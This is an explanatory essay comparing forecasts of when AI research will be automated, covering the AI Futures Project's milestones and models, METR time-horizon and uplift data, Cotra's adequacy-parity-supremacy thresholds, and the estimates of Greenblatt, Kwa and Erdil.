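In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a date for automated AI research without using a comparison to the brain. In a 165-page essay, he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

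Aschenbrenner made his forecast by counting orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, and the abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) gives the main steps. In the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, models went from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Effective compute was growing by about one OOM a year, half from physical compute and half from better algorithms. At that rate, four more years would add about four OOMs, though *From GPT-4 to AGI* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) allowed for 3 to 6. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or giving a model things like memory and tools so that it can use abilities it already has. He concluded that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was likely by 2027.

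Aschenbrenner's growth rate has held up well, since it is close to the 1.03 OOMs a year that Alexander later reported. His estimate of what automated AI research requires is much less reliable. It relies on school ages, which don't measure capability in equal units, so another jump of the same size beyond a smart high-school student need not produce an AI researcher.

He then argued, as Cotra had, that automating AI research alone would be enough. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, he thought companies might run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers within a few years and make a decade's progress, at least five OOMs, in one year. At his rate, algorithms alone would add five OOMs in ten years, so adding them in one year would be the same tenfold speed-up that Cotra used.

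### Sharper milestones

"The work of an AI researcher" could mean what an average researcher does in a day or what a whole company's staff does in a year. The AI Futures Project replaced the phrase with choices that a company might face. It calls an AI an Automated Coder (AC) if the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For its simulations, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* adds that an AC must match the output of the company's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's compute.

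A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) passes a similar test for research as a whole. The company would prefer a staff entirely of AI researchers to the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR differs from an AC mainly in research taste, because an AC can implement any experiment but may be poor at choosing one. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best people in almost every field of mental work, so it is the closest of the three to the old "virtual human".

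The AC and SAR tests compare AI working alone with people working alone, but companies use both together. A company could therefore pass either test and still have good reasons to keep its staff.

### Time horizons in place of brains

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, effective compute still determines what AI can do. Cotra and Davidson based their estimates of the compute required on the human brain's computing power, whereas the new model estimates how much is needed to automate AI research by extrapolating performance on METR's software tasks.

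METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, based on its results on over a hundred tasks. The 80% horizon is shorter because the agent has to succeed four times out of five. Both horizons measure task length by how long a human expert would take, though the agent itself may take only a few minutes.

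METR earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks. A forum post about the new data, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

The simplest forecast extends this trend to whatever horizon seems sufficient for an AC. Suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour and an AC needs a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours). That takes 11 doublings, which is five years if the doubling time is 5.5 months, or three years and eight months if it is four months.

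In the AI Futures Project's model, progress slows if companies can no longer increase their compute and staff as quickly, and speeds up as AI takes over research. The forecasters also think the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

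This assumption has a large effect on the date. When Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replaced it with steady exponential growth, the model's date for an AC moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also assumed a doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. Kwa found that changing the parameter for faster-than-exponential growth could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

The horizons are becoming hard to measure. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The following month, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. Cotra explained in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the test had only 19 tasks that take a person more than eight hours, and the model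 had solved 14 of them at least once. She raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours, if it could still be measured by then.

Cotra also doubted that the concept works for very long tasks. Debugging one failing test is a single task, but a year-long project is often many shorter tasks put together. If AI agents could reliably do 80 hours of work and hand it off to one another, they might be able to handle projects of any length. She thought this would probably not work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

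The result also depends heavily on which tasks are tested. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, horizons were about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, he thought they were two or three times shorter than on METR's. Horizons on the two kinds of work therefore differ by five or six doublings, or about two years of progress at four months per doubling.

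### Later dates in December 2025, earlier dates in April 2026

The AI Futures Project's previous model, built for the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than an AC. With forecaster Eli Lifland's estimates, it gave January 2027. The December 2025 model gave December 2031 for the same milestone.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
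| AI helps less with research before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Research needs experiment compute as well as labour | About 1 year |
| Revised estimates, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |

The two-year delay comes from correcting two errors in the old model. It had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even as ideas became harder to find. It had also overestimated the uplift from AI that was only partway to a superhuman coder, and a bug caused about half of the overestimate. The forecasters said that correcting these errors and making other improvements to the model had changed their views more than any new evidence about AI had.

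The correction weakens the early part of Cotra's feedback loop, in which partly automated research brings full automation closer. The later part, after AI takes over research, is also uncertain. With Lifland's median settings, improvements in research taste alone do not make progress accelerate, because each doubling of uplift takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

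Both forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland moved his median for an AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because data might run short. He had learned to make such adjustments with his previous model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder when he chose 2030. Kokotajlo added a year to the model's dates, which gave him 2030 for an AC and 2031 for an SAR. He felt intuitively that an AC could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

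Three months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates forward again, each by about a year and a half. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AC is mid-2028 and Lifland's is mid-2030. They had concluded from METR's new measurements and the results of new models that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had expected this growth to slow as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning, but it had not yet done so.

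Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take roughly six months at the doubling rate he now assumes. If this simple calculation is about right, up to a third of the shift in his forecast came from deciding coding was easier to automate than he had thought.

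### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

Kwa argued in February 2026 that time horizons were too poorly defined to support such detailed forecasts, and that uplift estimates would be better. Kokotajlo also wanted a reliable series of uplift studies to extrapolate. That August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made coding uplift their preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so subtracting one leaves AI's contribution. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. With a start date of August 2026, these estimates imply an AC in May 2028.

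Changing one of these inputs at a time gives quite different dates.

| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.2 today | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 4 today | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |

The alternative values all have some support. METR had measured uplifts as low as 1.04 to 1.2 in its later trials, though it thought these were underestimates. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4. Their reports implied a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for the unusually large jump at Claude Mythos. In the full AI Futures Model, an automated coder (AC) corresponds to an uplift of 32.

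One advantage of this method over time horizons is that raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the date by only about four months. But nobody has measured present uplift well, and the growth rate comes largely from self-reports. The growth rate may still be about right if employees overestimate uplift by the same proportion every year, but the forecast is too early if they exaggerate more as AI becomes more popular.

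In the other new method, the forecasters relate the leading AI company's revenue to the ability of its models, then guess how much the company will earn when AI can do all of its coding. In December they had considered a cruder method, extrapolating the leading companies' combined revenue of about $20 billion a year. If it grew 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, about the output of the whole world, around the end of 2031. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is unclear how much revenue would correspond to a given ability.

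All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for an AC, which he and his colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is limited confirmation because he chose the inputs for all three. The final forecasts combine the methods with each forecaster's own adjustments and assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
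|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10% dates are within five months of one another, while their 90% dates span 40 years. All three thought an AC might arrive very soon, but they disagreed, mainly about how long it could take if something went wrong.

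### The forecasts of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts considerably. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold acceleration from the assessment. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of an acceleration about that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. The acceleration was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas progress had previously seemed to be only 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

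All the forecasters now thought an SAR would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected an SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They based the new forecasts on several calculations.

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
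|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extra uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

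They also used a simple model of Davidson's, which puts superintelligence about a year away if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. That would mean an SAR sometime in 2027.

The straight-line calculation is probably the most informative, because it requires only that the pace of late 2026 continue, not that AI accelerate research any further. The calculation from self-reports gives the latest date of the group even though staff may exaggerate, but it also leaves out further acceleration.

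The February 2027 date deserves less weight. Lifland and colleagues obtained it by discarding every simulation that did not match METR's finding, so it comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. This method works if the model is sound and reality happens to match some of its more extreme settings. If the model has the wrong structure, the remaining runs could give wrong predictions about what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had missed the acceleration and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a smaller, 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted date moved later.

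The methods are also not independent. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate for that company had a wide range. If AI had accelerated progress by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.7, several of the forecast dates would be later.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's 2026 definitions focus on how much a company would lose without its people. In January, on Planned Obsolescence, she counted AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. She gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2026, and gave AI that dominates the top experts in every field a 5% chance by then. She thought firing the staff in January would have more or less halted progress.

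The 25% was arbitrary, as she said herself. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she described three thresholds that a field passes on the way to complete automation:

- **Adequacy**: AI can make some progress with no people at all, however slowly.
- **Parity**: removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy**: removing the people would speed progress up.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors have raised harvests enormously but still do nothing without an operator. Chess has reached supremacy, since a person who helps a chess program can only make its play worse.

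Parity is well short of full automation. Suppose a company would lose 80% of its pace without AI and 60% without its people. It has passed parity, because losing AI would slow it more than losing its people. But the 60% loss is still much more than the 25% Cotra allowed. Parity is closer to the SAR test, except that AI only has to beat the company's own staff, rather than the best researchers in the world.

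Cotra warned that when a forecaster expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily "double or triple" the median wait. Her own rough guesses were that AI research would reach adequacy within about two years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within one more year. The wait is therefore about two, four or five years for milestones that might all be reported as automated AI research.

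She applied the same thresholds to AI production, which covers everything physical that AI depends on. Greenblatt gives her medians as early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production. Her 2022 argument had combined physical automation with the automation of science. With separate production milestones, forecasters can ask how soon physical automation follows the automation of research.

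Cotra made these forecasts before METR's assessment. In November, Cotra called it the most important AI risk news in a couple of years and wrote that, taken at face value, it implied much shorter waits than most outside researchers had forecast.

### Greenblatt's forecasts and the gaps between medians

In spring 2026 Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and AI agents had done far better than he expected on large software projects that are easy to check. He had thought time horizons on such projects would be only about four times longer than on METR's tasks.

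Greenblatt set a higher bar for full automation than Cotra did, requiring that firing all the people slow progress by no more than about 5%. He gave a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and perhaps a 26% chance of full automation by then. The choice between these two definitions hardly changes his forecast, presumably because he expects AI to advance quickly once it reaches parity. Cotra's warning matters more for the choice between adequacy and parity, which she put two years apart.

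His median was early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to maintain AI's physical basis and win wars. He described his numbers as unstable and had moved towards later dates in the week before he published them.

Greenblatt also gave a median of about 1.75 years for the time between research parity and TED-AI, if parity arrives before 2035. He pointed out that subtracting his median date for parity from his median date for TED-AI, which gives about 3.5 years, is not a correct way to estimate this gap.

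This happens because each stage has some chance of taking a very long time. Suppose the wait for parity has a 60% chance of being two years and a 40% chance of being six. The next stage has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five, however long the first took. The median waits are two years and one year, which add up to three. But both stages have only a 36% chance of being short, so the median for the two together is seven years. Subtracting the first stage's median from that total gives five years for the second stage, although its own median is one year.

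The error affects tests of Cotra's claim that transformation follows soon after automated research, because comparing two published medians will usually give a longer gap than the forecaster expects.

### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa wanted to know whether its conclusions depended on all that detail. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he built one with eight. Its first equation gives the rate at which software improves:

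rate of improvement in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so L is divided by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

The second equation links automation to effective compute, C × S. Rearranged slightly, it is:

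f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows. If v is one third, which is within Kwa's range, AI that can do 90% of the tasks needs 9³, or 729, times as much effective compute as AI that can do half. Reaching 99% takes 99³, or about a million, times as much. Reaching 99.9% takes about a thousand times more than that, and no amount of effective compute brings the share to 100%.

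Kwa assumed that at the start of 2026 software was improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes about 5.4 years. If AI could already do half of the tasks in January 2026, which is the top of Kwa's range, it would reach 99% in mid-2031. The full model also includes lower starting levels of automation, slower compute growth after 2029, and the speedup in research from automation. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

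Most of Kwa's simplifications make his forecast date later. He assumed that effective compute never produces faster-than-exponential gains, that extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for a shortage of human work, and that AI never does every task. He also assumed that extra compute can always make up for a shortage of labour, which makes the date earlier.

The model doesn't separate research taste from coding, so its 99% falls between an AC and an SAR. The date depends mostly on β and v, and hardly on the relative importance of labour and compute, because labour and compute both increase quickly. Kwa thought any reasonable model would give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or somebody deliberately slowed it. That is a strong claim for a model he built in about 15 hours from what he called educated guesses. He gave the exact dates little weight and could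 not test the model on earlier years, when AI had automated almost nothing.

Its most useful feature may be that it gives a date in the early 2030s without relying on time horizons or on the assumption that moved the AI Futures Model's date by two decades. The result still depends on how much effective compute each further bit of automation needs, the same uncertainty that Davidson represented with his effective FLOP gap.

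### Erdil's later date

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still expects a longer wait. In a conversation with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that over the next three years AI would speed up its own development enormously with a fixed amount of compute and real-world data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and thought AI was slightly more likely than not to automate the whole research process in 2027. Patel's summary of the discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040.

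Patel's summary doesn't define the term, which could mean all remote work or all work of any kind. Either would be a much higher bar than automated AI research. It is also unclear whether the change from Erdil's earlier forecasts, such as 20 years for all remote work, reflects a change of mind.

Erdil is also less relaxed about the near future than the median suggests. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Both men agreed that their difference was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require serious planning.

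### The medians side by side

These forecasts differ in what they define, when they were made and what they assume, so the table below does not rank forecasters by optimism. The first three rows are comparable because they share a definition, a date and the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The two parity forecasts are also close, although Greenblatt's definition compares firing the people with going back to the AI of 2020, and his forecasts mostly ignore aggressive government action.

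Rows from before METR's assessment should not be compared with rows from after it. Lifland's August median for an AC is later than the date he and his colleagues gave in November for an SAR, even though an SAR is the harder milestone. Only the November row reflects METR's finding, and it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Erdil's row is not comparable with any of the others because its milestone is undefined and probably much broader.

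| Definition | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC: the company would rather lose its human engineers than its coding AI | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | November 2027 |
| AC | Halstead | August 2026 | January 2029 |
| AC | Lifland | August 2026 | January 2030 |
| SAR: AI researchers alone are preferable to the world's best researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
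| Research parity: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | Cotra | Early 2026 | Early 2030 |
| Research parity, compared with the AI of 2020 | Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Early 2031 |
| AI can do 99% of AI research tasks | Kwa's model | February 2026 | 2032 |
| "Full automation", undefined | Erdil | November 2026 | 2040 |
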